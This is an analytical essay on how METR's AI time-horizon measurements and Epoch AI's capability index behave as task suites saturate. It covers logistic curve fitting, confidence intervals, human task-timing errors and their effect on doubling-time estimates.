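# Whether AI capability trend lines hold when their task suites saturate

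## Capability trend lines and why task suites run out

A capability trend line plots the performance of successive AI models on a fixed measure against their release dates. People use it to judge how capable the newest models are and how fast capability is growing. The best-known line comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems for risky capabilities. METR estimates the task length, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time.

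In May 2026 METR could establish only that the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was at least 16 hours, because its tests included almost no longer tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's running results page, has since included a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The only point METR could not place on the trend line was the newest, which matters most for judging whether progress has sped up.

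### Why a fixed suite wears out

A task suite is a fixed set of tasks that every model attempts under the same rules. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes METR's original suite of 170 tasks. The shortest take a person a few seconds at most, such as identifying which of four files probably contains a password. A mid-length task, writing a script that converts data from one format to another, takes 56 minutes, and the longest tasks take around 30 hours.

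Holding the tasks fixed makes a model from 2019 comparable with one from 2025. If the tasks changed with each release, a rise in the pass rate could come from either better models or easier tasks.

A fixed set of tasks measures ability well only within a limited range. Models can move through that range quickly, as the research organization Epoch AI's data on three mathematics benchmarks (task suites on which many developers report scores) show. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Meta's LLaMA-7B scored 11% in February 2023 and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 92% a month later. GPT-4 scored only 1% on a mock version of the AIME, a hard competition for high-school students. By August 2025, GPT-5 had reached 91% on that test, and only the much harder FrontierMath, where it scored 27%, still left it much room to improve. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks usually last one to three years. *A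 Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports that some last only months.

A suite can also lack tasks easy enough to measure weaker models. Kwa and colleagues wrote 66 of their tasks, each taking 30 seconds or less, so that the suite could measure models from before 2023.

A task suite is saturated when the best models pass so many of its tasks that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) define saturation more precisely: the top models' scores must be too close together to tell apart statistically and near the highest score anyone can reach in practice. When only the first condition holds, they call it stagnation. For example, the top models may all be stuck at 20%, and a new kind of model could spread the scores out again. They compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models on each of 60 benchmarks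 with the random error expected for a test of that size. They found saturation in 29, more often in older benchmarks. Keeping the test questions secret made little difference, while having experts curate them seemed to help.

The figure of 29 is less certain than it looks. Akhtar and colleagues take the best observed score as the ceiling, so a benchmark can count as saturated even when models score low on it, if their scores are close together. When they changed their assumption about how random error shrinks with the size of a test, more than three quarters of the benchmarks moved to a different category of saturation, although their ranking from least to most saturated stayed much the same. The conclusion that older benchmarks are more saturated than newer ones is therefore safer than the conclusion that half of all benchmarks are saturated.

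Some of the ceiling also comes from the scoring. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Hu (2026) re-scored published runs on eight benchmarks, several of which produce a quantity such as a contest score or a speedup. On one, ALE-Bench, the contest scores separate the ten best AI agents, but all ten tie when scored only on whether they beat the median human. Hu proposes giving graded credit on the same tasks. This can keep some suites useful for longer, but it can do little for tasks with only two outcomes, such as many of METR's.

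### What the two best-known lines measure

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task at which it predicts the model will succeed with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and uses their working time as the task length. It then runs each model on the same tasks and estimates the length at which the model's chance of success falls to 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the horizon does not describe work in general.

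Kwa and colleagues wanted such a unit because ordinary benchmark scores gave them no meaningful way to compare GPT-2 with o1, two OpenAI models released five years apart. In their data, the horizon of the best models at each date had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

Epoch AI instead combines scores from 41 benchmarks, by its own count, into one scale of general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). When the same models have been tested on several benchmarks, their scores show which benchmarks are harder, and a model earns a higher index by doing well on the harder ones. Ho and colleagues, three of them at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, developed the method, and Google DeepMind funded the work. The scale has no natural unit. In one of Epoch AI's published tables, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has about 126 points and GPT-5 has 150, and the 24-point difference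 can be interpreted only through the benchmark scores that usually correspond to those index values.

Forecasters extend both kinds of line to guess what models will be able to do in a year or two. Safety assessors use them for more immediate decisions. Kwa and colleagues point out that many AI developers have committed to choosing their precautions according to measured capabilities. To do this, developers need a measure that still works on the newest model. Ho and colleagues argue that their combined scale could also be used to detect a much faster rise in capability, which might happen if AI begins to automate AI research.

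### Level, slope and doubling time

METR's line is easiest to read on a logarithmic scale, where the step from one hour to two is as tall as the step from eight hours to sixteen, so steady doubling appears as a straight line. The doubling time is the calendar time the frontier horizon takes to double, so a shorter doubling time means a steeper line. The ECI has no doubling time because its zero is arbitrary, and a score of 150 does not mean twice the capability of a score of 75. Its growth is measured in points per year.

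Level means a model's value on the scale, and slope means how fast the frontier value rises. Either can be wrong while the other is right. The following example uses four invented models, released six months apart, and two faulty instruments.

| Release | True horizon | Reading always twice too high | Reading from 2 to 4 times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 1 hour | 2 hours | 2 hours |
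| July 2025 | 2 hours | 4 hours | 5 hours |
| January 2026 | 4 hours | 8 hours | 13 hours |
| July 2026 | 8 hours | 16 hours | 32 hours |
| **Doubling time** | 6 months | 6 months | 4.5 months |

The constant error makes every level wrong by a factor of two but leaves the doubling time right. A forecast of when models will reach 32 hours is therefore early by only one doubling time, giving January 2027 instead of July. Kwa and colleagues rely on this property when they write that their long-range forecast would hold even if their absolute measurements were off by a factor of ten. A factor of ten is a little more than three doublings, so at seven months per doubling the error would move the dates by about two years.

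The growing error distorts the trend more. The true horizon doubled three times in eighteen months, but the measured horizon doubled four times, so the trend line shows a speed-up that didn't happen.

Real measurements show both patterns. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias the available data cannot rule out. That would understate the length of long tasks more than short ones and distort the slope.

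In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method (METR, 2026). The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less, so the uncorrected trend line had been slightly too steep.

To say that AI is improving exponentially, or that it is hitting a wall, we need a scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, just as one more degree Celsius always means the same amount hotter. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that no measure of AI capability has this property, which is an objection to the slope of any capability trend line. That seems right, and it limits what a doubling time can mean. "The horizon doubled in four months" is a definite claim about hours of human work on tasks like METR's, but the chart can't show whether the models became twice as capable in those months.

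### Three ways to continue a line

Once a suite saturates, researchers can extrapolate the old line, add harder tasks, or join other benchmarks to it.

In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to a horizon of one working month (167 hours) and projected that AI would reach it between late 2028 and early 2031. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a much shorter extrapolation by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra that was out of date almost immediately. In mid-January 2026 the best measured model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. At the trend's rate of a little under two doublings a year, the horizon would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of December. Cotra guessed 24 to allow for a possible recent speed-up. In February METR estimated the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. By early March Cotra, who had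 by then joined METR, thought the forecast was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours instead.

The measurement that contradicted this forecast was poor. METR's suite was nearly saturated, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval alone barely ruled out no progress since Opus 4.5. Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally and put more weight on simple counts. Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the suite's 19 tasks with an estimated length of more than eight hours. Agents had also produced a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take people weeks or months.

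Adding harder tasks keeps the unit and the method the same, and METR has done it more than once. Most tasks in its first suite, TH1.0, took people eight hours or less. METR released an extended suite, TH1.1, in January 2026, but its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February already described that suite as "now nearly saturated". In November METR reported on even longer tasks, called TH2. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that measuring those capabilities is becoming more difficult. Part of the difficulty is the time people must spend attempting the tasks. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and each attempt at a two-week task would add another two weeks. In March, Cotra doubted that METR could write suitable tasks fast enough to keep up through the end of the year,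 and wondered whether a project of several weeks is one long task or a bundle of shorter ones.

Researchers can avoid writing new tasks by combining existing benchmarks. This method, called linking, uses the models or tasks that different suites share to place their results on one scale. The scale depends entirely on that overlap, so Ho and colleagues left out every model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. Linking produces a line that outlasts any single benchmark, but the kind of task behind the line can change along the way, with the early part based on easy common-sense questions and the latest part on advanced mathematics.

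All of these methods add something to the line that did not come from the models: an assumed slope, a new selection of tasks, or a rule for weighing one benchmark against another. A suite artifact is a feature of the line that comes from the choice of tasks, scoring or fitting method. To tell whether a claim such as "the time horizon doubles every four months" reflects a suite artifact, a reader needs to know whether the same models would show the same slope with different tasks, scoring and fitting method.

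## How a time horizon is calculated, and what fails near the ceiling

METR reduces a model's results to two numbers, the time horizon and how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The calculation is short enough to follow by hand, and it shows how much of a horizon is based on tasks the model attempted and how much on the curve METR assumes. The horizon depends more and more on the assumed curve as a model nears the ceiling.

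### From attempts to a curve

METR's TH1.1 suite has 228 tasks. A model attempts each one several times, using a program that lets it run commands and see the results. Kwa and colleagues ran about eight attempts per task, and METR now runs six, according to its results page.

Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Most tasks have only these two outcomes, and for the rest METR sets a pass mark at human level, so a model that gets most of the way there still fails. In HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), which supplies 157 of the tasks, the pass mark is the target score that the human professionals were trying to reach. RE-Bench, a small set of research problems in machine learning, has no such target, because people had eight hours to do as well as they could. Kwa and colleagues therefore rated each of its tasks at eight hours and set the pass mark at the average score of people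 who worked for seven to nine hours. The other 66 tasks are the very short ones.

Many tasks belong to families of variants, such as making crossword puzzles of different sizes. A model that can do one variant can usually do the others, so 20 variants provide less evidence than 20 unrelated tasks. METR gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. The suite has about 80 families of 1 to 20 tasks each.

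METR then fits a curve that relates a task's length t, in human working time, to the model's predicted chance of success p:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability and gives exactly one half at zero. The predicted chance of success is therefore 50% when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other unknown, β, is the steepness, which sets how quickly the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and in this formula they equal (h/t)^β. Doubling the length of a task halves the odds if β is 1, but divides them by only about 1.5 if β is 0.6.

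A fitting program looks for the values of h and β that make the model's actual passes and failures most probable. It fits each model separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the existing horizons. The approach comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. METR's main change is to measure a task's difficulty by how long humans take to do it, so that only the model's ability has to be estimated.

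### Reading off the horizons and their intervals

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve, as h × (1/4)^(1/β). For a model with a β of 0.6, that is about a tenth of the 50% horizon. Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's original paper, warns in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026) that the 50% and 80% horizons are not independent measurements. The curve's two parameters, h and β, cannot describe its top and bottom separately, so a model that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. The formula also cannot give a credible horizon at higher reliability levels. With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, it gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take around 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths.

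METR estimates a horizon's uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many resampled versions of the data. For each version, a program draws task families at random, allowing repeats, so some appear more than once and others drop out. It then draws tasks within those families, and attempts within those tasks, in the same way. The 95% confidence interval spans the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. It shows how much the result might have differed with another draw of similar tasks, but it doesn't account for kinds of task that the suite lacks.

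The uncertainty in a horizon estimate depends much more on which tasks are sampled than on chance differences between attempts at the same task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks 90 minutes to three hours long, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data for 26 models and found that all attempts by a given model at a given task ended the same way 83% of the time. If the attempts were independent, a curve like METR's would predict about 60%. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide far less information than single attempts at eight tasks, and running the models more often on the same tasks would do little to narrow the intervals.

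METR fits the trend line to the logarithms of the models' horizons, and the line is much more precise than any single horizon. On the original suite, the doubling time was 212 days, with an interval from 171 to 249. Kwa and colleagues explain that most of the error in the horizon estimates is shared across models. If the suite happens to contain unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the slope hardly changes.

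### Two curves for the same model

METR puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours and its 80% horizon at about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. Its predicted odds of success on a 30-hour task are therefore (12/30)^0.6, or 0.58, which is a 37% chance. A curve with a 9-hour horizon and a β of 0.92 would give a 25% chance on the same task.

| Length of task | Predicted success, h = 12 hours and β = 0.6 | Predicted success, h = 9 hours and β = 0.92 |
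|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 88% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 68% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 53% |
| 16 hours | 46% | 37% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 25% |

For tasks that take four to eight hours, the two curves' predictions are too close to tell apart with any realistic number of tasks. The predictions diverge on longer tasks, but only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30. On those five, the predicted number of solved tasks differs by about half a task. Short tasks are far more numerous, so in practice they determine which curve fits better.

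METR obtained the 9-hour curve in its March 2026 study of how sensitive the horizons are to analysis choices. It took Opus 4.6's results and replaced every failure on a task under 15 minutes with a success. A model with those results would be strictly better than the real one, but its 50% horizon came out at 9 hours instead of 12, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to a little over two hours.

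This happens because the program scores a curve by the logarithm of the probability it gave to each result. A failure that the curve put at one in a thousand therefore counts about ten times as heavily as one it put at one in two. Models occasionally fail tasks that take a person a minute. A steep curve gives these failures almost no probability, so the program fits a flatter one. The formula uses the same β at both ends, so the flatter curve also predicts more success on very long tasks. For most models, results on long tasks limit this effect. Opus 4.6 was the only model whose 50% horizon fell substantially in METR's test, probably because it was closest to the suite's ceiling.

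A theory of how agents fail could have filled the gap beyond 30 hours. Some analysts have tried to derive one from the curve by asking whether the risk of a fatal mistake in each minute falls as a task goes on, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that this can't be determined from the curve. Whenever β is below 1, the same curve can result from a risk that rises, falls or, if some tasks are riskier than others, stays constant during each task. Both curves in the table have a β below 1, so this reasoning rules out neither.

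Repeated attempts at the same tasks could reveal more, but only if the first hour of a long task is as hard as a task that takes one hour. Zhao tested that assumption on two open models with a generated task that could be checked step by step. Asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate even on the steps that both versions shared. The task was artificial and the result may not carry over to METR's tasks, but it is a reason to be cautious about predicting success on a week's work from success on a day's.

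### How far analysis choices move the result

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the fitting program, a penalty that grew with the square of β. Adding such a penalty, called regularization, is a common way to keep estimates from becoming extreme, but here it made every curve too flat. Flattening a curve tilts it around the middle of the data, which moves the point where it crosses 50% away from the middle. Strong models' horizons therefore came out too long and weak models' too short, which made the uncorrected trend line too steep. The largest correction, 20%, is about a third of a doubling.

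METR tried about ten alternatives to the logistic curve. Some allowed for a small chance of failure on even the easiest tasks. Others gave less weight to surprising results, or dropped the formula and averaged the results of tasks of similar length. Across the reasonable methods, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of two. The horizons of other models generally varied less. Most of the alternatives shortened the 50% horizons of recent models.

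METR compared the curves by leaving out one task family at a time, fitting each curve to the rest, and predicting the results on the missing family. A logistic curve with the same steepness for all models predicted best. Estimating the steepness, β, separately for each model apparently adds more noise than information. METR's tables imply that with a common steepness the horizon of Opus 4.6 is only a little over 8 hours, which weakens the case for the published figure.

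Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with their own tests, and the common steepness did better than METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures. They then improved on it by letting difficulty rise unevenly with task length. In their fit, tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The correction mostly affects models from the GPT-4 period, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide. I don't find that agreement very reassuring, because all the curves were fitted to tasks that stop at 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian expect that longer tasks could bring another flat or steep stretch.

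The choice of tasks can matter more than the choice of curve. METR has published 34 of the 228 tasks, including all five from RE-Bench, and keeps the others private. When METR used only the private tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Four RE-Bench tasks account for nearly all of the difference. Opus 4.5's success rates on them ranged from 0% to 50%, and Opus 4.6's from 86% to 100%.

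That pattern would fit a model that had seen the tasks in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorized them. The model is also unusually good at this type of problem, where the aim is to get the highest possible score. METR concludes that the high scores are probably genuine and that the episode shows how much a few tasks can change the horizon, which these four moved by 40%.

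The 80% horizon is even less settled, and its level depends heavily on the statistical model. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) refitted the data while allowing tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. METR had given Claude 3.7 Sonnet an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Moss found 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but less than one minute for tasks picked at random, because hard tasks lower the success rate more than easy ones raise it. Alexander Barry, the statistician who wrote METR's March study, replied that a similar model he had built gave recent AI models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The two results differ partly because the statistical models handle tasks with only estimated human times differently. The slope depends much less on the statistical model, and Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months was close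 to METR's.

### Wider intervals, and what they do to the slope

For most of the trend line's history, the intervals extended about a factor of two in each direction. They have since widened, mostly at the upper end.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Upper end compared with the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes | 4.2 times |
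| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 5.5 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 3.4 times |

Some of the reshuffled datasets contain hardly any long tasks that the model failed. The fitted curve then has little data to constrain it at long task lengths, so the horizon estimate depends mostly on the formula. The lower end of the interval is more reliable because it depends on tasks of a few hours, which the suite contains. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

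The interval for Mythos Preview is narrower than the one for Opus 4.6, but that does not make it a better measurement. Its upper end of 55 hours is nearly twice the length of the longest task, so it comes from extending the curve beyond the data. The bootstrap also assumes the curve is logistic. If the true curve has another shape beyond 30 hours, the interval could miss the true horizon.

METR points out that its alternative analyses mostly stay inside these intervals, and considers the limited choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any decision about fitting. That seems right for the level of the horizons, but most of the alternatives shorten the newest horizons and leave the older ones nearly unchanged, which lowers the slope. The argument that models share their errors doesn't make the slope more certain either. Older models fail the longest tasks whichever ones the suite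 includes, so the selection of long tasks affects only the newest models.

Overestimating a horizon near the ceiling by a factor of 1.5 has little effect on the long trend, but it can invalidate a claim about the past half-year. An error of that size adds 0.58 of a doubling. The horizon doubled at least 13 times between GPT-2, whose horizon was a few seconds at most, and Opus 4.6, so if only the last point is too high by that factor, the doubling time over the whole period changes by about 4%. If someone instead compares two models released six months apart and finds a doubling time of four months, they have measured one and a half doublings. If the newer model's horizon is too long by a factor of 1.5, the real increase was 0.92 of a doubling, and the real doubling time was about six and a half months.

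### Whether the method guarantees a straight line

A more basic objection is that METR's method would produce a straight line on a log scale almost regardless of how the models performed. The best-known version is *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. During 2025 the frontier horizon rose from about one hour to about four, and the original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. METR had published descriptions of their topics, and many were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems, which AI companies have their own reasons to train on. Solving one or two more of the 14 would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon, so a company could inflate its result without meaning to.

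The post's best example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It succeeded on about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long, which suggests a 50% horizon of more than an hour. METR's estimate was 59 minutes, because the model failed all six tasks between two and four hours long, mostly cybersecurity contests, and these failures lowered the whole curve.

The post also recalculates the horizons from each model's overall success rate, ignoring which tasks the model solved and fixing β at 0.7, and gets the same straight line. On this view, any new model that solves slightly more tasks will continue the trend, which "pops out almost tautologically from the logistic fit assumption".

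Several readers checked the claim about the logistic curve in the replies. A METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity, replaced the logistic curves with straight lines. Some of the fits were very bad, but the horizons still grew exponentially. Another reader assumed no particular curve and estimated success at each length only from tasks of similar length. This widened the intervals but did not change the overall trend. The post's author then wrote that the logistic fit probably did not matter.

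The post is right, though, that a horizon contains little information beyond the overall score and the list of task lengths, as the recalculation from overall success rates shows. If a suite's tasks were spread evenly over every doubling of length from one second to 30 hours, each of the almost 17 doublings would contain about 6% of the tasks. A model that solved everything up to a certain length and nothing longer would then double its horizon with every 6 percentage points added to its score. The real figures are close to this. According to one of the replies, Opus 4.5 solved about 75% of the tasks and GPT-5 about 70%, and Opus 4.5 had roughly twice the horizon. The spacing of the tasks thus determines how many percentage points correspond to a doubling.

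But the exchange rate does not include dates. In the best reply to the post, another reader wrote that whether a new model continues the trend depends on when it solves the additional task. The line would bend if models took seven months to gain 6 points and then 14 months to gain the next 6, and it would be flat for a year if they gained nothing for a year. Nguyen and Fithian make the same point about the calculation, which uses release dates only to place the finished horizons on the chart. The spacing of the tasks explains why steady gains in score look like exponential growth in hours, but not why the gains were steady, which depends on the models.

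The slope also stayed roughly the same when the range of tasks changed. When Kwa and colleagues dropped the 66 very short tasks and used only models released since 2023, the doubling time was 191 days, compared with 212 for the full suite and the full period. With the 2024 models alone, it was about three months, but that period is too short to support much of a conclusion about the method.

The worry about training is harder to dismiss. Companies can train models on any task that a program can grade automatically, and METR concedes that it is hard to build a suite of such tasks without overstating how well models do on real work. If the overstatement grows, for example because companies train more heavily each year on tasks like METR's, the measured slope will be too steep. Only different tasks could reveal this, because changing the curve or the weighting would still use the same results.

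Converting task results into a time horizon becomes unreliable near the ceiling. A percentage score flattens as it approaches 100%, which makes progress look slower than it is, while a time horizon rises steeply and makes progress look faster. If a model passes every task, no finite value of h fits best, because a longer horizon always makes the results slightly more probable. If it passes nearly every task, a few more passes on the longest ones can add many hours. The top of METR's scale, from 16 to 30 hours, is nearly a doubling but contains five tasks, so a model that solved two more of them could appear to have made months of progress.

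## Human working time as the unit that carries over between suites

A trend line can continue after its task suite saturates if new tasks can be placed on the same scale. METR's scale is human working time, so METR can place a new task by timing people on it, before any AI has attempted it. It doesn't have to run GPT-3 on a sixteen-hour project that the model would certainly fail. Most tests can't be extended this way. A teacher who adds harder questions to an exam, for example, has to give the old and new questions to the same pupils to find out how they compare.

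METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used human working time to place existing benchmarks on a common scale, including science questions, mathematics contests and competitive programming. Some of these benchmarks had timed human attempts and others had only estimated durations, and METR warns that the result for any single benchmark is noisy.

Human working time carries over well between suites only if the error in measuring it does not grow or shrink with task length. Tasks that take people an hour must also be about equally hard for an AI, whichever suite they come from.

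### How a task gets its length

The people whose times METR uses, called baseliners, are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years of experience on average. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. On the HCAST tasks, they worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating.

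Kwa and colleagues report that human baseliners succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. METR uses only the times from successful attempts, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the length of the task. It combines these times with the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n values. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Two hours is halfway between one and four on a scale that counts doublings, and one very slow person affects the geometric mean less than the ordinary average. METR estimates that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher.

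Some tasks have no usable human time because nobody attempted them or nobody succeeded. A researcher then estimates the length, sometimes with an expert's help, from looser trial runs and from similar tasks that people did finish. Kwa and colleagues estimated the lengths of 21 of the roughly 170 tasks in the original suite. In TH1.1, 29% of the lengths are estimates, according to Nguyen and Fithian. METR timed people on all 66 of the very short tasks, so about four in ten of the remaining lengths are estimates. As Cotra points out, estimates are more common among the long tasks, on which the newest models' horizons depend.

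METR timed the very short tasks differently. Its own employees did them in a web app that stopped the clock as soon as they chose an answer, so the recorded times leave out getting to know the problem. Kwa and colleagues noticed that AI success rates drop abruptly at about one minute, where these tasks end and HCAST begins. The two timing methods may not match, or tasks that require an agent to take several steps may be harder for AI than their length suggests. Either way, the scale is discontinuous between two sets of tasks that METR itself timed.

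Baseliners also come to each task without background knowledge, as a new hire or freelancer would. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters on a small set of problems from METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted. A problem that takes a contractor two hours might therefore take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes, so a two-hour horizon is much less useful to a company whose engineers know their code well.

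### Which errors change the slope

An error this large sounds fatal to the trend line, but whether it matters depends on its form. Suppose that the measured length of a task, M, is related to its true length, T, by

log M = a + b log T

The constant a multiplies every length by the same factor, while the coefficient b stretches or compresses the scale. If b is above 1, the measurements exaggerate the length of long tasks more than that of short ones.

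New labels on the tasks do not change which ones a model passes. A model with a true horizon of h therefore has a measured horizon h′, where

log h′ = a + b log h

METR's fitted curve is still logistic after this change, with a steepness of β/b instead of β, so the equation is exact.

Now let the true frontier horizon double every D months. With logarithms to base 2, log h rises by 1 every D months, so after t months it equals c + t/D, where c is its starting value. Substituting this into the equation for h′ gives

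log h′ = (a + bc) + (b/D)t

The measured doubling time is therefore D/b. The constant a appears only in the starting value, so it moves the line up or down without changing its slope.

If b = 1.1 and the true doubling time is seven months, the measured doubling time is 7/1.1, or about 6.4 months. The following table shows how large an error that requires, with a chosen so that one-minute tasks have no error.

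| True length | Measured length when b = 1.1 | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 minute | none |
| 1 hour | 1 hour 30 minutes | 1.5 times |
| 8 hours | 14 hours 50 minutes | 1.9 times |
| 30 hours | 63 hours 30 minutes | 2.1 times |

METR argues that because its task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, even an error that depends on length would not affect the long-run doubling time much. If METR overestimated the length of its longest tasks by a factor of two, relative to one-minute tasks, the doubling time would be wrong by 9%.

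The same factor of two distorts the doubling time more over a shorter period. Between February 2025 and February 2026, the frontier horizon rose from about one hour to about 12, doubling every 3.3 months. If the lengths near 12 hours are twice too long and those near one hour are right, the real rise was from one hour to six, with a doubling time of about 4.6 months, and b over this period is about 1.4. Tom Cunningham of METR has raised this problem. Most of the longer tasks have no timed human attempts, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could give a false picture of how much progress accelerated in 2025.

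Kwa and colleagues encountered a b above 1 when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real open-source software problems with annotators' estimates of how long each takes. The doubling time was around 70 days, compared with 104 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They found that the annotators had underestimated how long contractors take on the easiest problems, which made the weaker models' horizons too short and the trend line too steep. If this error explained the whole difference, b would be about 1.5.

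If the gap between contractors' and maintainers' times is about equally wide for short and long tasks, it affects only a. Switching to maintainers' times would then lower every horizon by two to four doublings without changing the slope of the line. METR's set of problems is too small to show whether the gap is that even. The choice between geometric and ordinary averages probably also affects mainly a, as does the choice of people, since METR expects that top engineers would be faster than its baseliners.

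### How noisy the times are

Besides these systematic errors, human times contain a lot of random error, which METR measured in its March 2026 study. For tasks that several people had finished, it compared the individual times with their geometric mean and found that 80% of single attempts were within a factor of about three of the true length. For tasks that were estimated first and later completed by people, 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four. In an earlier forum comment, Alexander Barry, who wrote the study, recalled hearing that only 60% of estimates for some of the tasks were within a factor of three, whereas the study implies about 70%.

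Averaging reduces this noise. The mean of four successful attempts will usually be within a factor of about 1.6 of the true length. By METR's figures, an estimate carries about half as much information as a single attempt.

Most of the longest tasks in a suite are probably shorter than their labels, because random errors in measured times don't cancel out at the long end of the scale. A task labelled 24 hours is more likely to be an overestimated 12-hour task than an underestimated 48-hour one, because the suite has more 12-hour tasks. A strong model that solves the longest tasks therefore gets credit for more hours of work than they require, and its 50% horizon comes out too long.

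The 80% horizon tends to err in the opposite direction. It depends on tasks that the model passes most of the time, and a long task whose label is too short adds unexpected failures among them. A short task whose label is too long only partly offsets this.

The simpler of METR's two corrections counts every task longer than eight hours as exactly eight. This lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15% and affected older models less. Some horizons stayed above eight hours, so METR concludes that they don't result from gross overestimates of how long the longest tasks take. This is only weak reassurance, because a horizon longer than the longest task comes entirely from extending the curve. The cap also doesn't correct errors below eight hours, such as a two-hour task labeled as six.

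The other correction, SIMEX (for "simulate and extrapolate"), relies on the fact that noise is easy to add even though nobody can take it out. METR added random errors of various sizes to the task lengths, created 200 altered datasets for each size, and recalculated the horizons. On average, more noise gave Opus 4.6 a longer 50% horizon. METR described the relationship with the formula

horizon with added noise ÷ published horizon = e^(kλ)

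Here λ is the variance of the added noise as a multiple of the noise variance already in the data, and k is the growth rate found in the simulations. The existing data have λ = 0 and noise-free data would have λ = −1, so the corrected horizon is the published one multiplied by e^(−k). For Opus 4.6, k is about 0.45. Doubling the noise variance lengthens the horizon by a little under 60%. Removing the existing noise shortens it by 36%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raises the 80% horizon by 9%.

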